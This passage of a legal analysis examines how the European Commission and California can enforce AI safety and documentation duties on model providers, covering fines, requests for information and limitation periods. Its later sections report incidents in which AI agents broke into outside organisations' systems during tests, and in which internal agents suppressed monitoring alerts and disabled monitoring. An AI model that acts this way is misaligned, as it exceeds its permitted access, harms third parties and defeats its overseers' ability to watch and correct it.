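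The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model. Under the implementing regulation, it can demand access to the source code, the model weights and the servers that run the model, along with every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. CCIA Europe called the access "clearly disproportionate" and pointed out that logging is a security measure, which a provider may need to meet the Act's cybersecurity duty.

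The Commission kept both powers but limited them. Access has to be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives, and the provider has to disable logging only as far as the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality require. CCIA Europe also complained that providers couldn't formally object to an expert. Providers can now submit "reasoned observations", but the Commission may dismiss the expert on that basis only if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert doesn't meet the Act's criteria, so few objections are likely to succeed.

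### Requested measures

The Commission can also tell a provider to change what it is doing. The European Commission's *Article 93* allows it to request:

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which contain the basic documentation duties and the duty of providers outside the EU to appoint a representative there
- measures to reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about one
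- a restriction on the model's availability, or its withdrawal or recall

The Act calls these requests, but a provider that ignores one can be fined for that alone.

The first item in Article 93's list doesn't include Article 55, which contains the extra duties for models with systemic risk. The Commission can therefore use Article 93 to request a missing training-content summary, but it can't so easily use it to request a missing Model Report. To get the report, it has to send a request for information or fine the provider for the underlying breach. This probably matters little in practice, since a request for information can cover the same document.

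Article 93 requires only that withdrawing a model be "necessary and appropriate", so in principle the Commission could order a withdrawal over a missing document. It would find it very hard to justify pulling a model from the market because a report was three weeks late. It would have an easier case if a provider had refused for months to show any risk assessment for one of the most capable models in the world.

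If a provider of a systemic-risk model offers commitments during the structured dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. Only commitments to reduce a systemic risk qualify, so a provider whose sole failure is a late document can't close its case by promising to be punctual, although the AI Office could accept an informal promise and take no further action. The Digital Omnibus gave companies under investigation over an AI system a broader option to offer commitments to comply with any relevant part of the Act.

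### Interim measures

The implementing regulation adds a power that isn't in Articles 91 to 93. Before it opens proceedings, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight. A missing document could count as the infringement, but to show urgency the Commission would also need some sign that the model itself was dangerous, such as an unreported serious incident.

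CCIA Europe asked the Commission to delete this power. It argued that an implementing regulation can't go beyond the law it implements, and that EU law allows interim measures against AI systems but not against general-purpose models. The Commission left the power in.

The objection is strong. Article 101 authorises the Commission to write "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for its fining procedure, and an order that keeps a model off the market before that procedure begins doesn't look like either. The Commission's best answer is probably that Article 93 already lets it request a restriction or withdrawal, so an interim measure only speeds up something the Act allows.

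CCIA Europe also objected that providers have no right to be heard before such an order. Article 94, on procedural rights (Mishcon de Reya, *Section 5*), may reduce this problem because it gives model providers the same procedural rights that companies have under the EU's market surveillance rules. But those rules let an authority act before hearing the company in urgent cases, and interim measures are always urgent.

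It is also unclear what happens to a provider that disobeys an order for interim measures, because the grounds for a fine in Article 101 do not mention them. The Commission would be safer sending an Article 93 request with the order, since ignoring such a request is expressly a ground for a fine.

### Preliminary findings and the reply

The Commission opens formal proceedings when it is considering a fine. Christoph describes the powers to request information, evaluate a model and request measures as designed to escalate in sequence. That sequence is sensible, but the law does not require it. The Commission could open proceedings after a single unanswered request, or without having sent one.

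If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it closes the proceedings by a decision. When a downstream provider's complaint started the case, the Commission must let the complainant comment first. CCIA Europe opposed this requirement and wanted the Commission to reopen closed cases only on significant new evidence. The final text kept the complainant's right to comment. It lists several reasons to reopen a case, such as misleading information from the provider, but also allows other grounds.

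Before the Commission can fine a provider, it must send the provider its preliminary findings. Under the Commission's implementing regulation, the provider has at least 21 days to reply, starting on the working day after it receives the findings. A company that receives them on Monday 4 October 2027 would have until at least 25 October. The Commission can grant an extension, and it may ignore anything that arrives after the deadline. The reply can't exceed 50 pages, with single line spacing, 12-point type and at most 4,700 characters a page. Annexes that contain only evidence don't count towards the limit. The regulation has no provision for an oral hearing.

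The March draft set a minimum of 14 days, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). CCIA Europe asked for at least four weeks, and up to two months in complex cases, which it described as the standard in EU competition law. The Commission chose 21 days and didn't adopt CCIA Europe's proposal for a waiver of the page limit.

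Neither limit should be a problem for a provider arguing about dates, since showing when a report was finished takes fewer than 50 pages. A dispute about whether a risk assessment was good enough is much harder to fit into the space. The provider may have to defend dozens of technical tests and will be tempted to move the argument into the annexes, which the Commission could then count towards the limit.

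### Access to the Commission's file

The provider can ask to see the evidence only after it has received the preliminary findings. It gets every document the findings mention, with other people's business secrets blacked out. Outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the provider has named in advance can normally see the whole file without redactions, except for the internal documents of the Commission and other authorities. They must not pass on what they read to the provider, but they have one week to ask the Commission for a version of a particular document that the provider may see.

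This could make it hard for a provider to defend itself in a case that started with a customer's complaint. The provider's engineers know best whether the customer received the technical information it asked for, but they may see only a redacted version of the correspondence the customer submitted.

In the section of its response on the rights of the defence, CCIA Europe said that the draft allowed too much access to the file. It wanted the Commission to disclose material to third parties only when they needed to know it, and to give companies more than a week to object to the disclosure of documents they considered confidential. Wide access would hurt the association's members if their own documents were in the file on a competitor. The Commission kept both unredacted access for outside advisers and the one-week limit.

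### Four grounds for a fine

The Commission can fine a provider that has intentionally or negligently done any of the following, according to the European Commission's text of Article 101:

- infringed the relevant provisions of the AI Act
- failed to comply with a request for a document or information, or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information
- failed to comply with a measure requested under Article 93
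- failed to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation

A single missing document can lead to two fines, one for failing to write it and another for how the provider responds when the Commission requests it. A provider that never writes the technical documentation required by Article 53 has infringed the Act. If the Commission then requests the document and the provider doesn't answer, it has also failed to comply with a request. If the provider instead writes the document after the request and backdates it, it has supplied misleading information.

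A provider that hasn't drawn up the required documentation is better off saying so. Article 91 lets the Commission request documentation that the provider has "drawn up", so replying that no document exists is probably a correct answer. The provider would be admitting that it failed to draw up the documentation, but it probably wouldn't commit a second infringement by answering incorrectly.

Article 101 doesn't settle whether two infringements mean two fines, each with its own maximum. EU law forbids punishing a company twice for the same conduct, so a provider might argue against a second fine because both infringements concern one missing document. This argument would be weak against a fine for a backdated document, because falsifying an answer is a different act from failing to write a report. It would be stronger if the provider had failed to produce the same document twice. In both cases,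 the total must still be proportionate.

The scope of the rule on misleading information is also uncertain. The words "supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" could cover a false statement that nobody requested, such as one in a Model Report that a company sends because the Code requires it. The Commission's non-binding summary of the article refers only to requested information. On that narrower reading, a false Model Report would be punishable only if it involved a breach of the Act itself. The Commission can avoid the problem by formally requesting the report and seeing whether the company repeats the false statement.

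### The maximum fine

The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's total worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum therefore exceeds EUR 15 million only for providers with turnover above EUR 500 million.

| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUR 10 million | EUR 0.3 million | EUR 15 million | 150% |
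| EUR 100 million | EUR 3 million | EUR 15 million | 15% |
| EUR 500 million | EUR 15 million | EUR 15 million | 3% |
| EUR 2 billion | EUR 60 million | EUR 60 million | 3% |
| EUR 20 billion | EUR 600 million | EUR 600 million | 3% |

Article 101 sets the same maximum fine for all four grounds, so a large provider could face as high a maximum for a false answer as for releasing a model without assessing its risks. Christoph gives a lower maximum, 1% of turnover or EUR 7.5 million, for providers that fail to answer requests or refuse access to a model, but Article 101 contains no such tier. The figures match the Act's separate penalties for misleading the authorities about AI systems, which may be where they come from.

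The maximum fine can exceed a small company's annual revenue. Article 99, which covers fines for AI systems, requires penalties to take account of the interests of small and medium-sized enterprises and their "economic viability", as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 99* shows. Article 101 has no such clause, so a start-up would have to rely on the general rule that fines must be proportionate. That rule should be enough to prevent a ruinous fine for a late document.

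Article 101 also doesn't specify what event the "preceding" year comes before. The natural reading is the year before the Commission's decision, as in EU competition law. The choice of year matters for companies growing as fast as the leading AI developers. If a provider's turnover is EUR 1 billion in the year before it breaks the rules and EUR 8 billion in the year before the Commission decides, the maximum fine rises from EUR 30 million to EUR 240 million while the case is under way. The provider would argue that a slow investigation shouldn't increase its fine, and the Commission could lower the actual fine for that reason.

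### What sets the amount

When the Commission sets a fine up to the maximum, it has to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, but Article 101 has no formula for calculating the amount from these factors. Submitting a report 21 days late is a short breach and, if the report turns out to be complete and the model safe, not a very grave one. A fine near the maximum would be difficult to defend unless the provider had concealed something.

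The Commission must also consider a company's commitments under the Code, which could raise or lower the fine but don't protect the company from one. According to the introductory text of the Digital Omnibus, codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and don't create a presumption that a company complies with the law.

The Code may make more difference to whether a case starts. Christoph notes that, in its guidelines, the Commission promises signatories more trust and warns other providers to expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones. Each request is another chance to answer late or wrongly, so a provider that stays outside the Code has a higher risk of a fine even if its safety documents are as good as a signatory's.

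### Whose turnover counts

Many AI developers belong to larger groups, so the maximum fine can depend on whether the Commission counts the turnover of the whole group or only that of the company that provides the model. Suppose a subsidiary with a turnover of EUR 400 million develops a model, and its group has a turnover of EUR 100 billion. The maximum fine is EUR 15 million if only the subsidiary's turnover counts and EUR 3 billion if the group's does.

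Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11 understanding fines under the AI Act* describes the Act's fines as based on worldwide group turnover. The wording supports this well for AI systems. Springlex's *Article 99 Penalties* gives the maximum as a percentage of turnover "if the offender is an undertaking", and in EU competition law an undertaking is a whole economic unit, which can include a parent company and the subsidiaries it controls. Article 101, which covers model providers, does not use that word. It sets the maximum as a percentage of "their" turnover, meaning the providers' turnover, and the Act defines a provider as a person or body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark.

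The Digital Omnibus makes it less likely that the difference is an accident. One of its new provisions refers to systems developed by "providers forming part of the same undertaking", so a provider there is clearly smaller than an undertaking. A company could also argue that courts shouldn't stretch the words of a penalty provision to make the fine 200 times larger.

The Commission could reply that Article 101 requires fines to be "dissuasive", and that a group could otherwise escape a large fine by putting its models in a subsidiary with little revenue. It might also show that the parent company is itself the provider, because it had the model developed and sells it under its own trademark. That would often be true, and the Commission would then not need to argue about the meaning of "undertaking".

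The wording favours counting only the provider's own revenue, while the purpose of the rule favours including the whole group's. The EU's courts have often preferred purpose in cases about fines on large groups, so a provider shouldn't rely on the narrower reading, but the question is more open than short summaries of the Act suggest. It doesn't arise under the state laws' test for which developers are large, because that test expressly includes affiliates' revenue.

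### Periodic penalty payments

A periodic penalty payment is a sum that a company owes for each day it fails to obey an order. It would be useful for dealing with a missing document, since the total would rise until the company delivered it. These payments appear once in Article 101, in the sentence on how to set "the amount of the fine or periodic penalty payment", and several times in the implementing regulation's rules on time limits.

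No provision seems to let the Commission impose periodic penalty payments on a provider for breaking the rules on models. The opening words of Article 101 authorise only fines. The article also lets the EU Court of Justice review decisions "fixing a fine", but doesn't mention periodic payments. The implementing regulation can't create a power to impose them either, because its legal basis is Article 101.

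Under Article 75c of the Act, which the Digital Omnibus added in July 2026, the AI Office can impose payments of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover for each day of delay (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 75c AI Act Non-compliance, fines and periodic penalty payments*). For a company with an annual turnover of EUR 2 billion, the maximum is about EUR 274,000 a day. But the article covers only AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly, mainly products that a company builds on its own model and systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines.

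This makes it harder to read an implied power into Article 101. The legislators wrote an express rule for AI systems, with a list of the orders it can enforce and a daily maximum, and left Article 101 unchanged. The stray references are probably left over from drafting, since the limitation rules in the implementing regulation closely resemble those in the EU's Digital Services Act, which does provide for periodic payments.

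A straightforward way for the AI Office to deal with the gap is to repeat its request for the missing Model Report, since each refusal could be a new infringement, and to raise the eventual fine for the long duration of the breach. If the provider also runs a chatbot on its model, a less direct option is to investigate the chatbot. The office could then order the company to hand over information and impose daily payments until it complied. Some of that information could be useful in a case about the model, but a court would probably object if the office used the investigation only to obtain the Model Report.

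### How long the Commission has

The Commission has five years from the day of the conduct to impose a fine. If the conduct continues, the five years begin only when it stops. If a provider hasn't written a required document, the period starts on the day it delivers the document, so it can't wait for the limit to expire. A false answer to a request has its own limitation period.

The limitation period starts again from zero whenever the Commission takes a step in its investigation, such as requesting information or access to the model, opening proceedings, or even inviting the developer to a structured dialogue. The total cannot exceed ten years, plus any time the Commission's decision spends before the Court of Justice.

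Suppose a provider ends a breach on 14 April 2027 by handing over a missing document. If the Commission does nothing, it can't fine the provider after April 2032. If it sends a request for information on 1 March 2030, the limit moves to March 2035. Later requests could extend it again, but not beyond April 2037. A company should therefore keep records of when it finished each safety document for at least ten years. The state laws require it to keep unredacted copies for only five.

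CCIA Europe wanted the list of interrupting steps to be exhaustive, so that other actions by the Commission wouldn't restart the period. It also proposed that an interruption pause the period instead of restarting it, and that the ceiling be absolute. The final text has none of these changes, and any action the Commission takes for the purpose of its investigation still restarts the five years.

Once a fine is final, the Commission has five years to collect it. That period restarts if the Commission, or a member state acting at its request, takes steps to enforce payment.

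### Review by the EU's courts

A provider can challenge the fine in the General Court, which is part of the Court of Justice of the European Union. The loser can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law.

Judges usually review whether the Commission broke the law and leave policy choices to it. For fines, Article 101 gives them "unlimited jurisdiction", so they can cancel, reduce or increase the amount. A provider that challenges a EUR 5 million fine for a late document could in theory end up with a higher one. Increases have been rare in EU competition cases, where the courts have the same power, so the risk shouldn't deter a company with a good argument.

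The first fine for a documentation failure would give the courts a chance to settle several of the questions above, including whose turnover counts.

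## What the Commission has done with its powers since August 2026

By 4 December 2026, four months after gaining the power to fine model providers, the Commission had sent formal requests for information to more than 30 companies. It had announced no formal proceedings, orders or fines.

One group of requests concerns missing documents. The others mostly concern how companies secure, test and monitor their models. The matter closest to formal proceedings is about AI agents that broke into other organisations' computers.

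| Date in 2026 | Event | Mainly about |
|---|---|---|
| 31 July | Officials say OpenAI and Anthropic have told the Commission about hacking by their models | Conduct |
| 24 August | Requests on safety and security go to some developers of the most advanced models | Conduct |
| 24 August | Requests on copyright and training content go to more than 30 companies | Documents |
| October | The Commission's technology chief names OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of requests | Conduct |
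| November | The Commission is reported to have asked both companies for more details | Conduct |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that formal proceedings against both are planned | Conduct |

### From informal talks to formal requests

In the year before the fining power began, the AI Office relied on persuasion. According to the European Commission, the office received information from providers of the most advanced models and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office's approach in that period was very cooperative.

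Persuasion produced few training-content summaries. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, assessed five published summaries in March and found that four met the Act's standard, while Microsoft's summary for its Phi model did not. OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none. Some of those four came from small open-source teams, so it's hard to argue that the task is too burdensome for a large company.

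The grace period for models released before August 2025 excuses some missing summaries, but the leading developers release new models several times a year.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on Monday 24 August, according to Mätzler. A law-firm article on Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, which is almost certainly wrong, because Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in an interview published on Wednesday 26 August that the requests had gone out that week (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The later date may come from a LinkedIn post Virkkunen published the following weekend, which Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) quoted on 1 September.

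### The questions about safety and security

The safety requests went to developers of some of the most advanced models. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies protect their models, physically and digitally, against theft by people or by AI. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor the use of their models after release. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

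The Commission did not send these questions to every provider of an advanced model. Virkkunen explained that it had already been in close dialogue with some of them, so a company that answers informal questions well may avoid a formal request.

Although the questions concern conduct, companies that signed the Code should already have much of the answer in writing, because their Frameworks and Model Reports are supposed to explain their security measures and use of outside evaluators. A company that neglected those documents would have to reconstruct the information before the Commission's deadline and could be fined for getting it wrong.

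### The missing training summaries

The copyright requests are the closest thing to a documentation case so far. The Commission has asked more than 30 companies to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules and to provide summaries of their training data.

Sources differ on how the Commission chose these companies. Mondaq reports that they had not published training-data summaries and had also stayed out of informal talks with the AI Office. Euractiv reports that the Commission contacted developers that either hadn't published a summary or hadn't answered informal questions about copyright. A company without a summary could therefore have avoided a formal request by talking to the office only if Mondaq is right. Euractiv's version is probably more reliable because it interviewed Virkkunen, but neither source quotes the requests.

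The number of recipients is also slightly uncertain. Boursorama reports "more than thirty" in total, while Euractiv and Mondaq give that figure for the copyright requests alone. The Commission hasn't published a list of names.

The training-content summary suits a first documentation case because it should be public, so the Commission can see that one is missing without evaluating a model or inspecting a company's records. The Commission could therefore have immediately opened formal proceedings against a company that had released a model since August 2025 without a summary. It asked for the document first, which suggests that for now it cares more about getting the summaries than about punishing the delay.

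The Commission hasn't announced how many companies replied or how many summaries it obtained. A company that publishes its summary now is still late. If it released a model in November 2025 and publishes the summary in January 2027, the summary is 14 months late, and about five of those months fall after the fining power began.

### What a "simple" request requires

Mätzler reports that the August requests were titled "Simple request for information". This could mislead a company's lawyers, because the phrase has a technical meaning in the rules for AI systems. Mondaq explains that a company doesn't have to answer a simple request about a system such as a chatbot, though it can be fined for replying with false information. The AI Office must adopt a formal decision to compel an answer.

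Article 91, which governs requests about models, makes no such distinction, so a model provider has to answer any request or risk a fine. Before the power took effect, the Commission's Virkkunen said that requests for information would "become mandatory", according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

A provider that stayed silent might have a partial defence. The Commission must show intent or negligence, and the provider could say that the word "simple" led it to think a reply was optional. Article 91 also requires the Commission to warn in its request about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, but doesn't require a warning about silence. The argument wouldn't be very persuasive from a large company with specialist lawyers, though it could reduce a fine.

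The Commission can avoid the dispute by asking again. Euractiv reports that the Commission can send a new request if a company doesn't reply, and that the company then risks a fine. Article 101 doesn't require a second request, but sending one would leave the company with no plausible excuse for not replying.

A misleading answer is riskier for a company than silence, because sending the answer completes the infringement. If a company says it published its training summary in March when it did so in September, the Commission can open proceedings without repeating the question. Correcting the answer quickly might lower the fine but wouldn't undo the infringement. An incomplete answer carries the same risk, so asking for an extension is safer than sending a partial reply.

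### OpenAI, Anthropic and the escaped agents

The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic followed incidents that each company disclosed in July. OpenAI's incident was the attack on Hugging Face. In Anthropic's, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) explains that an error at Irregular, Anthropic's testing partner, had given the models real internet access when they should have been in a simulation.

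Both companies told the Commission about the incidents before the public knew, according to officials quoted on 31 July in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. One official said the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up more formally.

On 9 October, dpa's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026) reported that Virkkunen had named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of the European Commission's requests for information, along with several Chinese firms that she didn't identify. She met the AI Office's scientific panel the same day. The Commission's *AI scientific panel* page describes this as a special meeting on models escaping control, how well people can monitor models, and AI systems that improve themselves.

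Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating the two companies. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) cites Euronews as reporting that both had voluntarily handed over documents, and that the AI Office sent its requests because it judged the documents insufficient. Virkkunen's interview supports the existence of the requests, but Euronews is the only source for the reason behind them.

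It isn't clear how many requests each company has received. Virkkunen's October speeches described the same three topics as the August requests, so she may have been referring partly to them. But Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* says the Commission asked about the break-ins in October, and KultureGeek reports two requests to each company.

The Commission's later questions were more specific. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), a spokesperson said the questions covered the number of incidents, where these affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. According to KultureGeek, both companies' replies arrived on 24 November.

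### Does the Act cover a model in testing?

Lawyers quoted in Constantin's article argue that the Act's research exemption covers testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, however, said that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. In The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could enforce the law "starting from the testing phase" after such a loss of control.

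This explains why the Commission asked where the EU was affected. If every victim of an incident were outside the EU, an effect on the EU market would be harder to show. Punto Informatico reports that the targets of recent incidents included European websites, which would help the Commission show such an effect, although it doesn't specify which company's agents attacked them.

The Commission's second argument is that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, according to people familiar with its plans who spoke to Bloomberg. KultureGeek notes that Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce risks from the *development* of their models, which is hard to reconcile with the view that nothing a company does before release matters. The exemption would also be a weaker defence if the company was already selling one of the models involved.

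Timing is a separate problem, because the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's three break-ins happened before the Commission gained the power to issue fines on 2 August. As with documents that were late but finished before that date, the companies have a strong argument against a fine for a breach that had already ended. The Commission would probably need to show that some failing, such as an inadequate risk assessment, continued afterwards. The companies' answers to its questions about how they have changed their practices should help it find out whether one did.

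### A documentation issue within the conduct cases

The incidents may also raise a question about late reports. Both companies signed the Code, which sets a five-day limit for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. A company that tells the Commission before the public could still miss that limit, for example by investigating a breach for three weeks and briefing officials the day before its press release.

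The Commission would need to know when each company learned that its model was involved. Nobody has reported that either company missed the deadline, and the Commission hasn't raised the issue in its published questions. A case about a late report would be narrower than one about the adequacy of a company's whole safety programme, but it would face the same objections about testing and timing.

### Reported plans for formal proceedings

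On Friday 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month, but that the decision could slip to January. It cited people familiar with the matter, who asked not to be named because the information was confidential. A Commission spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Reuters couldn't immediately verify the report, according to Politis' *Έρευνες από την ΕΕ για τους κολοσσούς της Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης*.

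The spokesperson confirmed that there were no formal proceedings against either company at that point, but didn't deny the plan. Bloomberg's account is plausible, since the Commission already has replies from both companies. But some later reports presented the plan as certain, and the Commission could still ask more questions, decide that the research exemption applies, or delay because of trade tensions with the United States.

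If proceedings open, the Commission would still have to send preliminary findings and give the companies time to reply, so a fine before spring 2027 seems unlikely.

Other companies have had similar incidents. Google said in September that a Gemini model had entered three real companies' systems during a test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). According to Punto Informatico, Virkkunen mentioned Google DeepMind and Meta to the scientific panel, but Bloomberg's report of planned proceedings covers only OpenAI and Anthropic.

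In an open letter described by Uuk, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers ask the Commission to follow its requests with the full range of measures, from model evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also point out that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. This is a weakness in the record so far, because as far as is publicly known, the Commission has formally requested only information that companies write or select themselves.

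Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which wrote to the Commission before enforcement began, said the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Proceedings in December or January would fall within that period.

### Channels for complaints and tips

The AI Office opened three reporting channels around the start of enforcement: a complaint tool for the public, a whistleblower tool and a channel for downstream providers (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Only the last two cover a model provider's missing documents.

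A downstream provider can use its complaint channel to report any alleged breach of Articles 53 to 55 involving a model already on the EU market. The breach could be a missing training summary or missing technical information that the company itself needed. The European Commission accepts complaints in any official EU language and encourages supporting evidence. It gives each complainant a reference number and tells them if their complaint is ineligible, but its instructions give no deadline for dealing with complaints.

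The anonymous whistleblower tool would suit an engineer who knows that a colleague backdated a risk assessment, which no customer could discover from outside.

The people who most need the training summary are the least able to complain when it is missing. The summary is partly meant to let copyright holders see whether a company may have used their work. A publisher that has built a search assistant on a model with no summary can complain as a downstream provider, but a novelist can only write to the AI Office informally or ask such a publisher to complain.

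A well-supported complaint can give the AI Office grounds to send a formal request, as Mondaq notes. The Commission hasn't publicly linked any of its requests to a complaint. Complaints are unlikely to have prompted the August requests, because the complaint channels had been open for only about three weeks and the Commission could find the missing summaries by checking companies' websites.

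## California's civil penalties

If California's Attorney General thinks a developer has broken Senate Bill 53, he investigates, sues and asks a judge for a penalty under section 22757.15 of the Business and Professions Code. The state has no equivalent of the Commission's formal requests and preliminary findings.

As of early December 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta had announced no case under that section. He had sued OpenAI, but under older, more general laws.

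### The four failures

The section applies to large frontier developers and punishes four kinds of failure. Outsiders can spot some of them much more easily than others.

| Failure | Example | Who would probably notice first |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or incomplete document | A system card without the risk summaries | Anyone, if the document should be public; otherwise only the Office of Emergency Services |
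| False or misleading statement | A claim that outside experts tested a model when none did | Employees, or the experts |
| Unreported incident | Nobody tells the state that a model escaped control and injured someone | Victims or employees |
| Breach of the company's own framework | Releasing a model without a test that the framework requires | Employees, or readers who compare the published documents |

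The rule on false statements covers catastrophic risk, how the company manages it and whether the company is following its framework. Trivial errors don't count, because the statement has to be materially false or misleading. The rule also exempts statements made in good faith, but only if they were reasonable under the circumstances. An executive who said that outside experts had tested a model, and sincerely believed it but never checked, would be acting in good faith but probably not reasonably.

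CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the law as setting a high bar for reporting incidents, since it mostly covers events that kill or injure people or bring about a catastrophic risk. The July attack on Hugging Face isn't known to have hurt anyone or caused $1 billion in damage.

A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, even if no harm results, when this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI may have had to report this, depending on whether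 the agents used deception and how dangerous their behaviour was. The public can't check whether OpenAI filed a report, because incident reports are confidential.

The last failure in the table is unusual because the company writes the rule that it can be punished for breaking, and can also change it. A developer has 30 days to publish a material change to its framework, so it could drop a testing requirement on 1 March, release a model on 2 March and publish the change on 31 March. It would argue that it followed the framework in force on the day of release. The Attorney General could answer that the law requires a company to comply with its published framework, so an unpublished version doesn't count. The Attorney General's reading seems better, because otherwise nobody outside the company could know which rules applied during those 30 days.

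### The amount

A judge can impose up to $1 million per violation, "in an amount dependent upon the severity of the violation". The law sets no minimum and lists no factors for deciding the amount. A judge would presumably consider how long a failure lasted, whether the company hid it and whether it harmed anyone. Since the wording ties the amount to the violation's severity, a company could object if the state sought a larger penalty based on the company's wealth.

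The clause also allows only monetary penalties. It doesn't mention court orders, so a company could pay the penalty for a missing report and still not publish it. Senate Bill 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have let the Attorney General seek court orders, damages and attorney's fees. To force a company to publish a report today, the Attorney General would probably have to add a claim under another law.

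### How the Attorney General finds out

Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) reports that Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to enforce the state's new AI laws. Investigators may need that expertise to judge whether a company ran the tests its framework promises, but they can find a late or missing public document, such as a system card, just by comparing the developer's website with its release dates.

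Incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk go to the Office of Emergency Services, which can't sue. The version of the bill that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) analysed in July would have required companies to send incident reports to the Attorney General and publish their internal-use assessments. The final law made those assessments confidential.

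The office may pass incident reports on to "appropriate state agencies", but it doesn't have to. The law has no similar provision for the internal-use summaries, and it limits access to them to staff with a specific need to know. If a developer skips a quarterly summary, the office may be the only body outside the company that could notice. It could presumably tell the Attorney General that nothing arrived, since that reveals no secret content, but no rule requires it to. The Legislature could have avoided this gap by requiring the office to report missed deadlines.

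Members of the public can report critical safety incidents to the office too, but it only has to review reports from developers. People can also write directly to the Attorney General, whose department has asked for tips about AI incidents, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

### Employees as a source

Employees are the best source of information that isn't published on a website. The law protects safety staff who tell the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a violation of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They can also use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. They need only reasonable cause to believe what they report, so an engineer who sees that a required assessment has no author or date can report it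 even if an innocent explanation turns up later.

The rule doesn't list journalists or advocacy groups among the people an employee can tell. An engineer who gives a newspaper the same information would have to rely on other laws.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting process, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter. If a report said that a system card was missing, this could make it harder for directors who saw it to claim in a later case that nobody knew.

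An employee who alleges retaliation only has to show that the protected report contributed to the company's decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have made the same decision anyway. A court can order temporary protection while the case continues, and an appeal doesn't suspend that order.

These protections don't cover contractors. An earlier draft included them, but the Legislature removed that coverage in September 2025, so the rule leaves out the outside testers and auditors who may know best whether a test took place. Silencing employees breaches the Labor Code but isn't one of the four failures in section 22757.15, and the employee, not the Attorney General, would normally bring that case.

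### From subpoena to judgment

Senate Bill 53 gives the Attorney General no special investigative powers, so he has to use his general ones. The main one is the investigative subpoena, a formal demand for documents or answers that he can send before suing.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of OpenAI in September 2026 and served a subpoena around the end of that month. The state's complaint accuses OpenAI of answering with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), which relies on reporting by CyberScoop. OpenAI told NPR that it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to (*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). No court has ruled on the dispute.

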